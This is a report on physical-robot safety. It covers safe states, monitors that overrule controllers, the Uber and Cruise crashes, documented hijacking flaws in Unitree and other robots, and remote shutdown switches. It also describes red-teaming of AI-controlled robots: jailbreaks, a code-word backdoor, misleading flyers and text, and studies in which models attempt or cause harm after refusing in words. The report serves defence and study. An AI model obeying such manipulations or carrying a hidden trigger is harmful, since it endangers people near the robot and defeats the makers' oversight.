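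The committee draft ISO/CD 25785-1 is meant to fill the gap. It covers industrial robots with "actively controlled stability", which need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. The draft is still at an early stage. By June 2026 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) had begun consulting its robotics committee on the text. After the committee agrees on the draft, ISO (2026) requires approval from at least 75% of the national bodies that vote, followed by another vote on the final text. Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the working group, says in *how global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, which would mean publication around the middle of 2028.

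Aaron Prather, who led a study group on humanoid standards for the engineering association IEEE, gave a similar estimate in September 2025, expecting the work to take another 18 to 36 months. Oitzman (2025) concluded in *IEEE study group publishes framework for humanoid standards* that companies could not safely use humanoids close to people until the work was done. Companies still shipped humanoids to shops and parks in 2026, before it was finished.

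Even the finished standard would leave out most of those robots. It applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it would cover the example robot in a warehouse but not the same model in a home. It also leaves out hazards from dangerous loads such as acids and molten metal.

China may be the first to set binding rules. Xinhua's *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (2026) reports that on 2 December 2026 the country's industry ministry announced plans for a mandatory standard on the ethical design of humanoids and eight other mandatory standards, including ones on mechanical and electrical safety. These proposals are open for comment, and the announcement doesn't specify how a robot should stop. But since Chinese companies make nearly all the world's humanoids, a Chinese rule on falling could affect how robots are designed everywhere.

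### A safe state for each machine

The right safe state depends on what holds the machine up, what it is carrying and who is nearby.

| Machine | Usual safe state | What it must still be able to do | When that state is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric arm | Joints locked, motors off | Apply its brakes | It has trapped someone against a surface |
| Walking robot | Sitting or kneeling, motors off | Balance for a few seconds | It is on stairs or holding something hot |
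| Driverless car | Parked at the roadside | Steer, brake and see a gap | Someone is under the car |
| Drone | On the ground, rotors off | Stay in the air and find a clear place | People are crowded below |

SAE International, the engineering body that defines the levels of driving automation, uses the term *minimal risk condition* for a stable, stopped condition that lowers the risk of a crash when a car's trip cannot or should not continue. Parking at the roadside keeps the car out of traffic but requires steering and working sensors. A car can stop in its lane with little more than brakes, though another vehicle may then hit it from behind. Designers therefore rank the options and have the car take the best one it can still reach. The operator's emergency plan has to cover hundreds of cars stopping in their lanes at once.

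Vermeer and colleagues propose that any malfunctioning robot should first avoid people, then avoid critical infrastructure, and only then move to a safe-shutdown area to wait for repair. That area might be a marked corner of a room, the side of a road or a landing site, and a radio signal could mark its location. Under these priorities, a drone with a failing motor should fly past the nearest landing pad if people are standing on it, and land in an empty field rather than on a fuel depot.

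The order is sensible, but it assumes that the robot can still tell where the people are. A robot whose cameras have failed cannot follow the first priority, and it may do harm by carrying out the third. A robot that has lost track of the people around it should usually stay where it is, provided it can do so without falling.

### When permission ends in the middle of a task

A robot sometimes has to stop even though nothing is broken, for example because its owner changes her mind, a supervisor closes an area, or the maker suspends a task after an accident elsewhere. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, points out that withdrawn permission differs from a fault, because a safe action can still be unauthorised. Stopping halfway can also create a danger. Gill-Lakhowal recommends that engineers approve an exit for each point in a task, meaning a state the robot should move to if its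 permission ends there.

Suppose the example robot is carrying a crate from one floor of a warehouse to another.

| When permission ends | Approved exit |
|---|---|
| Before it lifts the crate | Step back and sit down |
| On a level floor | Put the crate down, then sit |
| On the stairs | Continue to the nearest landing, then put the crate down |
| While a worker is taking the crate | Hold on until the worker has the weight or has let go |

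Some industrial systems leave this step to a person. In the OPC Foundation's specification for glass-processing machines, the control system can withdraw permission for a job, but if the job is already running, a user must interrupt it first. This works in a staffed factory, but in a home at night, nobody may be available to interrupt the robot.

The maker should also set a maximum time and distance for each exit, because a robot allowed to "finish safely" could otherwise complete its whole task as part of the exit. Gill-Lakhowal advises recording how quickly a withdrawal reaches the motors and who approved the exit. A command that can halt robots remotely is also an obvious target for attackers.

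Gill-Lakhowal suggests testing the exits by withdrawing permission at random moments and comparing what the robot does with the approved plan. Random testing needs many trials. If a task lasts 60 seconds and the dangerous step lasts two, each trial has a one-in-30 chance of hitting that step. Twenty trials would miss it about half the time, and 100 trials about 3% of the time. Engineers should therefore also withdraw permission deliberately during the steps that worry them.

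### A monitor that can overrule the controller

A stop function is of little use if it depends on the part that has failed. The learned controller in a humanoid may contain billions of numerical settings, and no engineer can check how it will behave in every situation. An independent safety layer avoids that problem by checking only each action the controller is about to take.

The controller proposes a movement, and a much simpler program, the monitor, checks it against a few limits, such as hand speed, wrist force, body tilt and distance to the nearest person. If the movement is within the limits, it goes to the motors. Otherwise the monitor changes it, for example by slowing the arm, or hands control to a backup program that can do little except sit the robot down. Engineers can test the monitor and the backup thoroughly because both are small. The controller must not be able to bypass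 either one.

The idea predates robots controlled by machine learning. OSHA describes limiting devices that stop all motion of a factory arm at a set boundary and work independently of the program controlling the arm. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) describes how roboticists have long put external safety layers around even high-performing controllers, because sensors are imperfect and small deviations can add up.

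Deciding when to step in is the hard part. If the monitor waits until the robot is leaning too far to recover, the backup can only soften the fall. If it steps in at every wobble, the robot will keep sitting down in people's way, and they will try to switch the monitor off. Needless stops can also be dangerous. According to a University of York report on RECOLL, a demonstration in which people and a robot shared a workspace, the most dangerous situations came during and after emergency stops. Overly cautious safety rules had caused those stops, mostly after people had entered the space or interacted with the robot without any danger.

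### Safety inside the model or outside it

A simple monitor can measure a robot's speed, but it cannot detect that the person reaching for a knife is three years old. Engineers disagree about which part of the system should handle that kind of judgement.

Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, argue for keeping safety guardrails outside the model that controls the robot. In their design, one layer monitors what the robot perceives, plans and does. A second layer has two gates. The decision gate checks each plan and can reject it or ask the user to clarify. The action gate checks each movement just before it reaches the motors. Engineers can inspect, replace and update each part without retraining the whole robot.

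Their main reason is that once a model makes a bad decision, training alone does nothing to stop the arm from carrying it out. However well a model behaves on average, it will sometimes meet a situation unlike any in its training, and real-world training data contain few catastrophes. Alt's tests support this, since the models often pointed out a hazard and then went ahead anyway. Another reason for caution is that even the best of the 324 learned robot models assessed in *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen, 2026) met only a fraction of its 149 criteria for industrial use. The assessment relied largely on a language model, whose judgements the researchers checked against experts'.

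One reason to train safety into the model is that external rules have weaknesses. In an example from Kim and colleagues, a robot is carrying a hot pan to a counter when a child walks towards its path. A rule against hot objects near children blocks the plan, and the robot freezes with the pan in its hand. With a model that understood the situation, the robot might turn away and put the pan down somewhere else. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, imagine such a robot in a care home in 2036, with a model that detects hazards, considers several possible outcomes and picks the safest plan. Training of this kind has made chatbots noticeably better at following people's intentions, and it can shape every movement a robot makes instead of only vetoing the bad ones.

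Kim and colleagues reply that better guardrails could handle the pan too. The monitoring layer would set a region around the child that the robot must not enter, with a radius of 1 m for a hot object instead of the 0.3 m needed to prevent a collision. The action gate would then slow the robot and steer it to a more distant counter. If no safe route existed, the decision gate would intervene. This is a proposal illustrated with an invented case, and the difficult step is recognising that the pan is hot and that the person nearby is a child.

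That recognition will probably need another AI model, which brings back some of the original problem. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that two models from different companies may share training data and therefore make the same mistakes. A large model may also take too long to judge a plan, so they suggest that the action gate make the robot more cautious until the model answers. Ramnauth and colleagues describe the underlying trade-off between guardrails that cover many dangers weakly and those that cover a few strongly.

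The sensible design for the example robot combines learned safeguards with a small program that engineers can test fully. Training should teach the model not to offer knives to children, and a second model can check its plans. The small program should enforce the limits on speed and force and run the controlled descent, and neither model should be able to raise those limits or disable the descent. The maker should not count the second model as an independent layer without evidence that the two models fail separately.

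### Tempe, 2018: a backup that was not watching

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo, with its own automated driving system, and an employee sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in 2019.

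The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at about 70 km/h, which left ample time to stop. But the system kept changing its classification of her, from a vehicle to an unknown object to a bicycle, and each time it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside a crossing.

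The system recognised 1.2 seconds before impact that a collision was imminent, but it did not brake. Uber's engineers had worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so they had programmed a one-second delay in which the system could check the hazard or the operator could take over. The car covered nearly 20 metres in that second. Even after the delay, the system would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision entirely. By then it was too late for that, so the system sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. The car hit Herzberg at about 63 km/h.

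Hard braking would still have helped. If the brakes had responded at once, a car braking at 7 m/s², a strong stop on a dry road, would have slowed to below 30 km/h in the distance left 1.2 seconds before impact. Pedestrians are much more likely to survive being hit at that speed.

The Volvo also had a factory-installed automatic emergency brake, an independent monitor that could have overruled Uber's faulty system. Uber had set it to switch off whenever Uber's own system was driving. Volvo later simulated the crash in 20 variations, and its brake avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three.

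That left the operator, who had been looking at a phone streaming a television show and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB named this inattention as the probable cause of the crash and listed Uber's poor safety practices among the contributing factors. Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one a few months earlier, and it rarely checked whether they were watching the road. People find it hard to stay alert while a machine does nearly everything correctly. When Uber's system failed, it alerted the operator only about 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late for anyone to react. After the crash, Uber removed the delay and left Volvo's emergency brake switched on.

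### San Francisco, 2023: a fallback that did the harm

Uber's car failed to stop. Five years later, a driverless car from Cruise, a company owned by General Motors, stopped but then made things worse by trying to reach a safer state.

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing against the signal, throwing her into the path of the Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car braked but struck her at about 30 km/h, ran over her and came to a stop. It then pulled forward about six metres, reaching 12 km/h, with her trapped underneath. She survived with serious injuries.

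Cruise and General Motors commissioned a report from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, published in January 2024, which explains why the car moved again and includes a technical analysis by the engineering company Exponent. After a collision, the software either kept the car in place or pulled it over, depending on the kind of collision it had detected. It wrongly registered a side impact, for which the programmed response was to get out of traffic. A side camera still showed the woman's feet and lower legs. The system briefly detected them but did not classify or track them, so it did not register that anyone was under the car.

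Pulling over is a reasonable minimal risk condition after a minor scrape, since a car left in a traffic lane can cause another crash. In this case, the car moved to a safe place, the last priority on Vermeer and colleagues' list, when it had lost track of the person it should have put first. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that some kind of impact had occurred and would have investigated before driving on.

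Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its cars and changed it so that the cars would stay still after a similar collision. It estimated that, without the change, such an event could have recurred with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Few test programmes drive far enough to encounter such an event even once. California had already suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because company staff had not clearly told regulators about the dragging.

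A humanoid could make the same mistake. If the example robot falls and its software detects only a loss of balance, its programmed response might be to stand up again, pushing its hands and knees into whatever is beneath it. After any unexplained contact or fall, the robot should release its grip, keep its limbs still and stay down until a person has checked underneath. That person must then be able to lift or roll the 70 kg robot without relying on its software.

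## Protecting robots against hijacking

A speed limit or a controlled descent protects people only while the software that enforces it is intact. An attacker who takes over a robot may be able to remove the limit and block the descent. The maker therefore has to work out how an attacker could get in and how far one break-in could spread. It also needs a way to stop robots that no longer obey its commands.

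### Where an attacker can get in

Someone who can touch a robot can plug into a service port or fit a dangerous tool. This is easier with a robot in a park, where strangers can reach it all day, than with one locked in a warehouse at night. But an attacker with physical access can hijack only one robot at a time, and most known flaws don't require touching the robot. On 2 December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the hacker conference DEF CON, launched a database of publicly known weaknesses in robots, drones and their AI software. Of the 1,134 weaknesses it assessed, attackers could use 79% over a network or from nearby, and only eight required touching the hardware, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026).

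One way to hijack a robot remotely is through its radio links. Many robots use Bluetooth for their first setup and Wi-Fi afterwards, and anyone within range can try to connect.

Cloud services can let attackers reach a robot from anywhere in the world. Sinha and colleagues note that many learned robot models are too large to run on the robot, so the maker runs them on its servers and sends back commands. An intruder on that connection could watch through the cameras or move the arms. Shark's robot vacuums had a simpler cloud flaw. Each vacuum identified itself with a digital certificate, but someone who took the certificate from one vacuum could use it to command others in the same cloud region. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that Shark fixed this on its own servers in July 2026, so owners did not need to install anything.

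Attackers can also corrupt what a robot learns. In *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers*, DeGeurin (2026) describes computer scientists who gave an AI model a backdoor that a single code word could trigger. A robot with this backdoor could pass every test that didn't include the word.

Finally, an attacker can mislead the robot through its cameras without touching its software. At a Taiwanese security conference in 2026, the company VicOne showed a robot dog that made a heart shape when it saw a picture of a smiling woman. When a researcher held a flyer with bold words about combat in front of the picture, the dog raised its fists, according to iThome's *【臺灣資安大會直擊】當Physical AI走進現實，一張傳單就可讓機器人出拳攻擊*. VicOne sells robot security and had trained the dog itself, so the demonstration doesn't show how often this would work on commercial robots. Passwords and encryption would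 not have helped, because nobody had broken in. The best protection is the independent monitor, which limits speed and force even when the model misinterprets what the cameras show.

Researchers disagree about how well anyone can measure these dangers yet. The review *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", 2025) lists 39 attacks on humanoids and 35 defences, and uses them to score three robots between 39.9% and 79.5%. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025) argues that such frameworks are premature because hardly anyone has tested real humanoids. A maker could reasonably use the list of attacks as a checklist and put little weight on the scores.

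### Documented flaws in Unitree's robots

The best-documented cases involve Unitree, a Chinese company that shipped more than 5,500 humanoids in 2025, according to Unitree (2026). Its robots are cheap and easy to buy, so researchers examine them more than other robots. The number of flaws they have found is therefore poor evidence that Unitree's security is worse than its rivals'.

The first case is Unitree's Go1, a robot dog priced from $2,500. Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre found that it came with a remote-access service that Unitree had not disclosed to buyers. Anyone with the right digital key could control the dog, watch through its cameras and try to reach other computers on the owner's network. The researchers counted 1,919 Go1s that had connected to the service, including some at MIT and Princeton, according to CyberInsider's *Remote access backdoor discovered in Chinese robot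 dog Unitree Go1*.

Unitree was slow to act. The timeline in *CVE-2025-2894* (2025), a notice from the Texas hackers' group AHA!, begins with a public warning to the company in December 2023. Unitree cancelled the key in March 2025, within days of the researchers publishing their findings, and then closed the service. It said that hackers had obtained the key illegally and that its newer models were unaffected, according to Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025). The robot dog still had a second weakness, a widely known standard login. Changing it may stop the dog from working properly, according to heise online's *Security vulnerabilities in robot dog Unitree Go1 enable takeover*.

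Newer models had a different flaw. In September 2025, Makris and Finisterre disclosed that an intruder within Bluetooth range could take complete control of two Unitree robot dog models and two humanoid models. An infected robot could then infect others nearby without human help. Makris and Finisterre had contacted Unitree in May, but the company stopped replying in July, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025). Nine days after the public disclosure, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out soon. The flaw affected both dogs and humanoids because their software comes from the same code, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), a record from Spain's cybersecurity agency.

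In August 2026 another researcher, Olivier Laflamme, published a new way to take over Unitree's G1 EDU humanoid via Bluetooth. The attack worked partly because Unitree's cloud service released a robot's secret key to any customer with an account, without checking who owned the robot. Laflamme warned that an intruder could switch off collision detection on the robot, which weighs about 40 kg (quoted in Paganini, 2026, *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*). The attack could spread from one robot to another, but Laflamme tested this on only two robots in one room. Nobody has published a count of the robots exposed.

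This time Unitree responded much better. It added the missing ownership check about two months after Laflamme reported the problem and before he published. It also paid him a $5,000 reward. Flaws inside the robot took longer to fix because each machine needed new software. According to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026), no fixed version had been confirmed when Laflamme published. Unitree released an update on 1 September that reportedly blocks the attack, though Laflamme had not checked it.

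Slow repairs are common across the industry. The database launched in December lists a confirmed fix for only half of its 255 robot flaws, compared with 90% for AI software. Some makers may have fixed flaws without announcing it, but owners have no way of knowing.

### How one flaw reaches 50,000 robots

Suppose an attacker needs ten minutes beside each example robot to take it over. Reaching all 50,000 would take nearly a year of nonstop work, even ignoring travel. But if every robot checks the maker's server for new software once a day, an attacker who controls the server could reach the whole fleet within 24 hours.

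The usual defence against tampered updates is a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The robot rejects any update without a valid signature, so the safety of the whole fleet depends on one key and on the program that checks signatures. In February 2026 the US government's vulnerability database recorded that outsiders could alter Unitree's updates and the robots would still accept them as genuine. The flaw appeared to affect every current model, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), although there was no publicly known way to install an altered update without the owner noticing.

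The maker can also do the damage itself with a faulty update. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent one to its customers all at once, and about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed. The company withdrew it after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the computers by hand. If each of 50,000 robots needed a half-hour visit, 100 technicians working eight hours a day would take about a month, not counting travel.

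Updating 1% of the fleet first limits this kind of mistake. In the example, the first 500 robots work a total of about 4,100 hours a day, and the full fleet works about 411,000. The table shows what would happen if an update caused falls at each of three rates.

| Falls caused by the update | Falls per day if all robots update | Falls per day if 1% update | Chance that the 1% have no falls in three days |
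|---|---|---|---|
| One per 1,000 hours | 411 | 4 | Almost none |
| One per 10,000 hours | 41 | 0.4 | 29% |
| One per 100,000 hours | 4 | 0.04 | 88% |

In three days with 500 robots, the maker would see the worst fault but would probably miss the rarest. For a 95% chance of seeing the rarest fault, the maker needs about 300,000 hours of use, which takes 73 days with 500 robots or about a week with 5,000. It therefore makes sense to expand the update from 1% of the robots to 10% and wait again before updating the rest.

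Waiting is risky when the update fixes a security flaw. After three days, 49,500 robots would still be vulnerable, and attackers could compare the old and new software to find the flaw. If attackers are already using it, the maker might wait only a few hours at each step. It may also be able to protect the robots in the meantime by changing its servers, as Unitree and Shark did, or by switching off the affected radio link.

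A trial group doesn't help much against a malicious update, because an attacker with the signing key could write software that behaves normally for a month and then activates on every robot at once. The maker should keep the key on a computer with no network connection and require two people to approve its use. Each robot should install updates only while sitting down, and keep the previous version so it can go back if the new one fails.

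### RAND's pyramid

Securing robots individually may not be enough if millions could be hijacked together. Vermeer and colleagues, whose RAND paper includes the imagined attack on the Los Angeles ports, arrange their proposals in a three-layer pyramid. The bottom layer is design for safety, including software that copes with damage and people who monitor hazardous work. The middle layer is security against physical tampering and hacking. The top layer is law and regulation, including liability for makers, mandatory standards and bans on the most dangerous uses.

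Their main design principle is *least functionality*, meaning that a robot should have only the abilities its job requires. A robot that never needs to pick things up should have no hands, and one that does a slow job doesn't need fast motors. Anyone who wants to add an ability should have to justify it. The principle still works after a break-in, because a hacker can remove a speed limit written in software but can't add hardware such as arms.

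The table lists some of RAND's other example measures. It also gives a likely drawback of each, most of which the paper doesn't discuss.

| Measure | Purpose | Likely drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Install updates only at authorised wired charging stations | Prevent hijacking by radio during an update | A bad update still reaches every robot that charges that day |
| Give authorised people an encrypted wireless override | Let them steer a robot away from danger | Stolen access gives an attacker the same control |
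| Make robots obey keep-away signals | Protect sites such as fuel depots | A fake transmitter could trap or divert robots |
| Make robots broadcast their location and status | Show that an approaching robot is harmless | A hijacked robot could broadcast a false status |
| Keep artificial general intelligence (AGI) out of robot controllers | Stop a very capable AI from acting through robots | Regulators would have to define AGI and inspect for it |

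Vermeer and colleagues would also ban some combinations of abilities. Civilian robots could not carry weapons, and fully autonomous systems could not make, assemble and deliver hazardous materials unless the benefits justified the extreme risk. They worry most about robots that move easily, have skilful hands and carry a computer powerful enough to run AGI. They suggest banning such robots from some sensitive places and regulating them carefully elsewhere.

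They concede that the abilities that make a robot dangerous also make it useful, and that few measures, if any, would restrict combinations of abilities without risking economic competitiveness. Bans would also be hard to enforce. A malicious builder would ignore them, a legitimate one might follow the wording while defeating the purpose, and inspectors might not keep up with so many machines. The paper doesn't estimate what each measure would cost or how much risk it would remove, so it is more useful as a list of options than as a case for any particular one.

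### The remote shutdown switch

A remote shutdown switch lets an authorised person stop one robot, or a whole fleet after a bad update. An ordinary switch is least reliable during a hijacking, even though using it is the obvious response.

The stop command usually goes through the robot's main computer, so an intruder who controls that computer can block the command. An attacker can also use software to cut off the person trying to send the command. In July 2026 INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity agency, published details of three flaws in the Vision 60, a robot dog made by the American company Ghost Robotics. One allowed an attacker on the local network to disconnect the operator and prevent them from regaining control (*Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60*, 2026).

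Another of the three flaws allowed someone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi to trigger the emergency stop without logging in. The robot could therefore be stopped by a stranger or kept running against its operator's wishes. The agency knew of no fix for any of the three flaws.

A false stop is more serious for a large fleet. On average, about 17,000 of the example fleet's 50,000 robots are working at any moment. If 2% of those are on stairs, carrying something hot or supporting a person, one false command to the whole fleet would cause about 340 dangerous stops. The maker can reduce this risk by giving each site its own shutdown key. A thief who stole the key for a warehouse with 50 robots could stop only those, of which about 17 would be working. A command to stop the whole fleet should need approval from two people, who must be on call at all hours so that the rule doesn't delay a stop in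 a real emergency.

The best defense against hijacked robots is a separate physical circuit between the battery and the motors. It would have its own radio receiver, a small backup battery and a simple processor that the main computer could not reprogram. Sinha and colleagues ask more broadly whether safety can move from software into hardware, since attackers can bypass protections that exist only in software.

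On a walking robot, the circuit also has to run the controlled descent, so it needs its own connection to the joints and the tilt sensor. That adds cost, and a more complicated circuit is more likely to have flaws. The timer that cuts the power if the descent fails should be on this circuit too, where an intruder in the main computer can't disable it.

A thick basement wall or an attacker jamming the radio can keep a stop signal from reaching a robot. The maker could have robots sit down whenever they lose contact, but then an ordinary network failure would stop them all. A reasonable compromise is to let a robot carry on for a few minutes, finish or abandon its task safely, and then sit. Each robot also needs a stop button on its body that works without a radio. Strangers will sometimes press it for fun, but they can only stop one robot at a time.

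### General-purpose and foreign-made robots

Vermeer and colleagues argue that a general-purpose robot is riskier than a specialised one because a hijacker can do more with it. But one humanoid that can unload boxes, clean and fetch tools may cost less than three specialised machines, and a country that restricts such robots could lose the industry to its rivals. A hijacked specialised robot, such as a car, can also be deadly. Physical limits suited to where each robot works seem more practical than a blanket ban on general-purpose robots. The home version of the example robot could have weaker motors than the warehouse version, and a hacker could not make them stronger.

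The dispute over foreign-made robots is mostly about China. John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House of Representatives committee on China, called the Go1 service an "intentional and dangerous breach of our national security" in a statement to Axios. Makris, who helped find the service, could not say whether it was deliberate or sloppy programming. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the security company Alias Robotics, told IEEE Spectrum that he had also found Unitree robots sending data to servers in China without notifying their owners.

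A strong argument for restrictions applies even if a robot's software has no flaws. A maker can already change its robots through ordinary updates, so a government with power over the maker could order it to send a harmful one. Inspecting today's software can't rule that out. RAND also warns that dependence on Chinese suppliers could enable large-scale spying and sabotage. The United States has restricted foreign drones, and in December 2025 its communications regulator stopped approving new foreign-made models, though it soon allowed exceptions.

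Buying from a domestic company doesn't make a robot secure. The Vision 60 and Shark's vacuums come from American brands, and both had serious flaws. Since Chinese companies make nearly all humanoids, a broad ban on Chinese robots would also leave buyers outside China with few humanoids to choose from. It seems sensible to keep robots under a rival government's influence out of military bases and power stations, and to apply the same security rules to every maker everywhere else. Buyers can also reduce the risk by insisting on the right to test and approve each update before their robots install it.

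### Legal duties now and in 2027

The European Union has the broadest rules. Since August 2025, radio equipment that connects to the internet has had to meet cybersecurity requirements before companies can sell it there. Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has also required makers of connected products to give authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using a flaw, and a fuller report within 72 hours. This duty doesn't cover a flaw that only researchers have found, so it would not necessarily have forced Unitree to report the Bluetooth problem.

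Cars fall under separate United Nations regulations, applied by the EU and Japan, that require carmakers to manage cybersecurity and software updates throughout a vehicle's life. Britain has banned universal default passwords on connected consumer products since April 2024. The United States has no general federal law on robot cybersecurity, though California requires connected devices to have reasonable security features. The 2025 version of ISO 10218, the industrial robot standard, covers cybersecurity where it affects safety, but compliance is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

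Two larger changes are due in the EU in 2027:

- From 20 January, the Machinery Regulation will require makers to protect safety-related control systems against accidental and deliberate corruption, including foreseeable attacks. Where relevant, autonomous mobile machines will also need a way for a supervisor to stop them remotely.
- From 11 December, the main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act will apply. Makers may not sell a product with known exploitable flaws, and they must normally provide security updates for at least five years.

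These laws don't require the maker to update 1% of the fleet first, or to put the remote stop on a separate circuit. A robot could therefore meet the 2027 rules and still have a remote stop that fails when an intruder controls its main computer.

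## Testing with red teams

A robot maker can test whether its remote stop survives a break-in by asking a red team to attempt one. The term comes from the military, where a team playing the enemy looks for weaknesses in a plan. Companies routinely red-team chatbots, but Sinha and colleagues describe the practice as still new in robotics.

An ordinary test measures how well the robot does its job in expected conditions, such as how often it delivers a crate undamaged. A red team starts with an outcome that the robot must never cause and searches for conditions that produce it. Because of this search, the robot usually fails much more often in red-team tests than it would in normal use, so the failure rate doesn't show how often accidents will happen. A tabletop exercise tests people instead of robots by having staff or officials talk through their response to an invented emergency.

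### How an exercise works

Suppose a red team has two weeks to test how the example robot hands over a kitchen knife. The team and the maker first agree on the scope and write down the forbidden outcomes, many of which come from the hazard list. Each outcome has to be specific enough to score. For example, two people watching a recording would probably agree on whether the blade came within 10 cm of someone's skin.

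Some forbidden outcomes develop over time. In *RedVLA*, a study of robot arms, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish harm that happens at once, such as a single collision; harm that builds up through repetition, such as repeated knocks against the same object; and harm that requires one event to follow another. For example, letting go of a knife may be dangerous only after the robot has turned the blade towards someone.

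The red team needs people who understand the robot's software and people who know the setting, such as a parent of small children. Some members should have had no part in the design. The team and the maker also need to agree on how much access testers will have. Testers with the least access can only give instructions and rearrange the room, as a customer could. Those with the most can examine the model's internal workings, which helps them find flaws faster and lets them simulate an attacker who has stolen the software.

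Most of the search usually happens in simulation, because testing safety in the real world is slow, expensive and, as Sinha and colleagues put it, "unsafe by definition". The team then repeats some scenes on a real robot, with a blunt blade and a doll in place of a child. *Inspect Robots* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) describes free software for such hardware tests. Testers specify the scene, the instruction, the scoring rules, the time limit and the number of trials. Programs called guards check every movement and can change or block it, so testers can allow the behaviour they are studying and prevent other damage. The paper cites an earlier evaluation that had to stop after OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra damaged the hardware.

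Scores should separate what the robot attempted from what it completed. In *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting*, Grover (2026) had GPT-6 Astra control a cheap robot arm and gave it three obviously dangerous instructions, such as putting a knife in a toy basket. The model attempted the harmful action in all 15 trials but completed it in only four. The other 11 failed because the model handled the arm clumsily, so a better robot would probably do more harm. Sinha and colleagues also want scores to reflect severity, since a chipped cup matters less than a cut hand.

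After the test, the maker repairs the flaws and the team tries again. Grover's repair was to ask the model, before the first movement, whether it would carry out the instruction. The model declined all 15 harmful instructions and accepted all 15 harmless ones. But Grover tested this check on recorded images, so it is unclear how well it would work on a moving robot or catch a danger that arises mid-task. A proper retest repeats the scenes that failed, adds new ones of the same kind, and includes ordinary tasks to see whether the repair made the robot less useful.

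### From tricking robots to ordinary accidents

*Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (2024) showed that people could trick robots controlled by language models into ignoring their safety rules. Researchers have since built defences, such as the one in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025), which checks a robot's plans against rules set by its designer.

Newer tests have also found that tricks are often unnecessary. Leet and colleagues gave six AI models four plainly unsafe instructions, with 20 trials of each. Four of the models usually refused to stab a baby doll. But every model refused each of the other three instructions, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner, in at most 5% of trials.

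Refusing harmful requests doesn't stop a robot from causing harm by accident, so red teams now also look for harmless tasks that become dangerous in certain situations. *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer*, an article from the University of Pennsylvania's GRASP robotics lab, gives the example of pouring hot water when someone's hand is in the way.

### RedVLA: harmless tasks in dangerous scenes

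Zhang and colleagues tested six vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movement. In each simulated scene they kept the instruction harmless and the task possible, but added one object that could lead to an accident. They watched where the gripper travelled and grasped during the ordinary task, then put the object there. If nothing went wrong, they moved it closer to the gripper's path and tried again, up to ten times.

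Unsafe behavior ranged from 64.9% of trials for OpenVLA to 95.5% for π0.5, a more capable model. Immediate harms were the easiest to cause, at over 95% on average, compared with 66.1% for harms that required one event to follow another. The researchers chose where to put each object, so these rates don't predict how often a robot would have an accident in a real kitchen. Some of the arrangements, such as a knife lying across a plate, are ordinary, however.

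More capable models behaved unsafely more often. OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of OpenVLA, completed 97.1% of ordinary tasks, up from 76.5%, but its rate of unsafe behaviour also rose, from 64.9% to 90.5%. One likely reason is that a less capable model often fails to reach the dangerous object. A maker should therefore repeat the red-team test whenever an update makes the robot better at its job.

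The results also held in a small test on real hardware. Zhang and colleagues ran two of the models on robot arms, using three tasks that the arms normally completed more than 90% of the time. When the researchers laid a knife on the target object or stood cups in the arm's path, the arm grasped the knife or knocked over the cups in more than 80% of trials.

To reduce unsafe behaviour, the researchers trained a small program to monitor one model's internal signals and halt the arm when it predicted danger. On simulated tasks used in training, the rate of unsafe behaviour fell from 90.9% to 31.4%. On two new tasks, it fell from 98.3% to 46.7%, and the arm's completion rate on ordinary tasks dropped by 10 percentage points. The program is useful as one layer of protection, but relying on it alone would be reckless.

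### RedPhys: wrong answers about physical scenes

In *REDPHYS*, Lou, Zheng and Zhao (2026) tested how easily an attacker can make a model misjudge a physical scene. They gave 13 models 832 images, each with a question, such as what a car will do next or whether a gripper has finished its task. The cases covered driving, handling objects, grasping, physics, first-person assistance, diagnostics and general questions about scenes. The researchers then altered the images or the text in 12 ways.

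The models answered 32.9% of the questions wrongly even without an attack. Adding misleading instructions to the text raised the average error rate the most, to 64.8%. The least effective method changed only a small patch of the image, to imitate something an attacker could place in a real scene, and barely raised the rate, to 33.0%. The study is therefore stronger evidence about attackers who can tamper with a robot's inputs than about those who can only change its surroundings.

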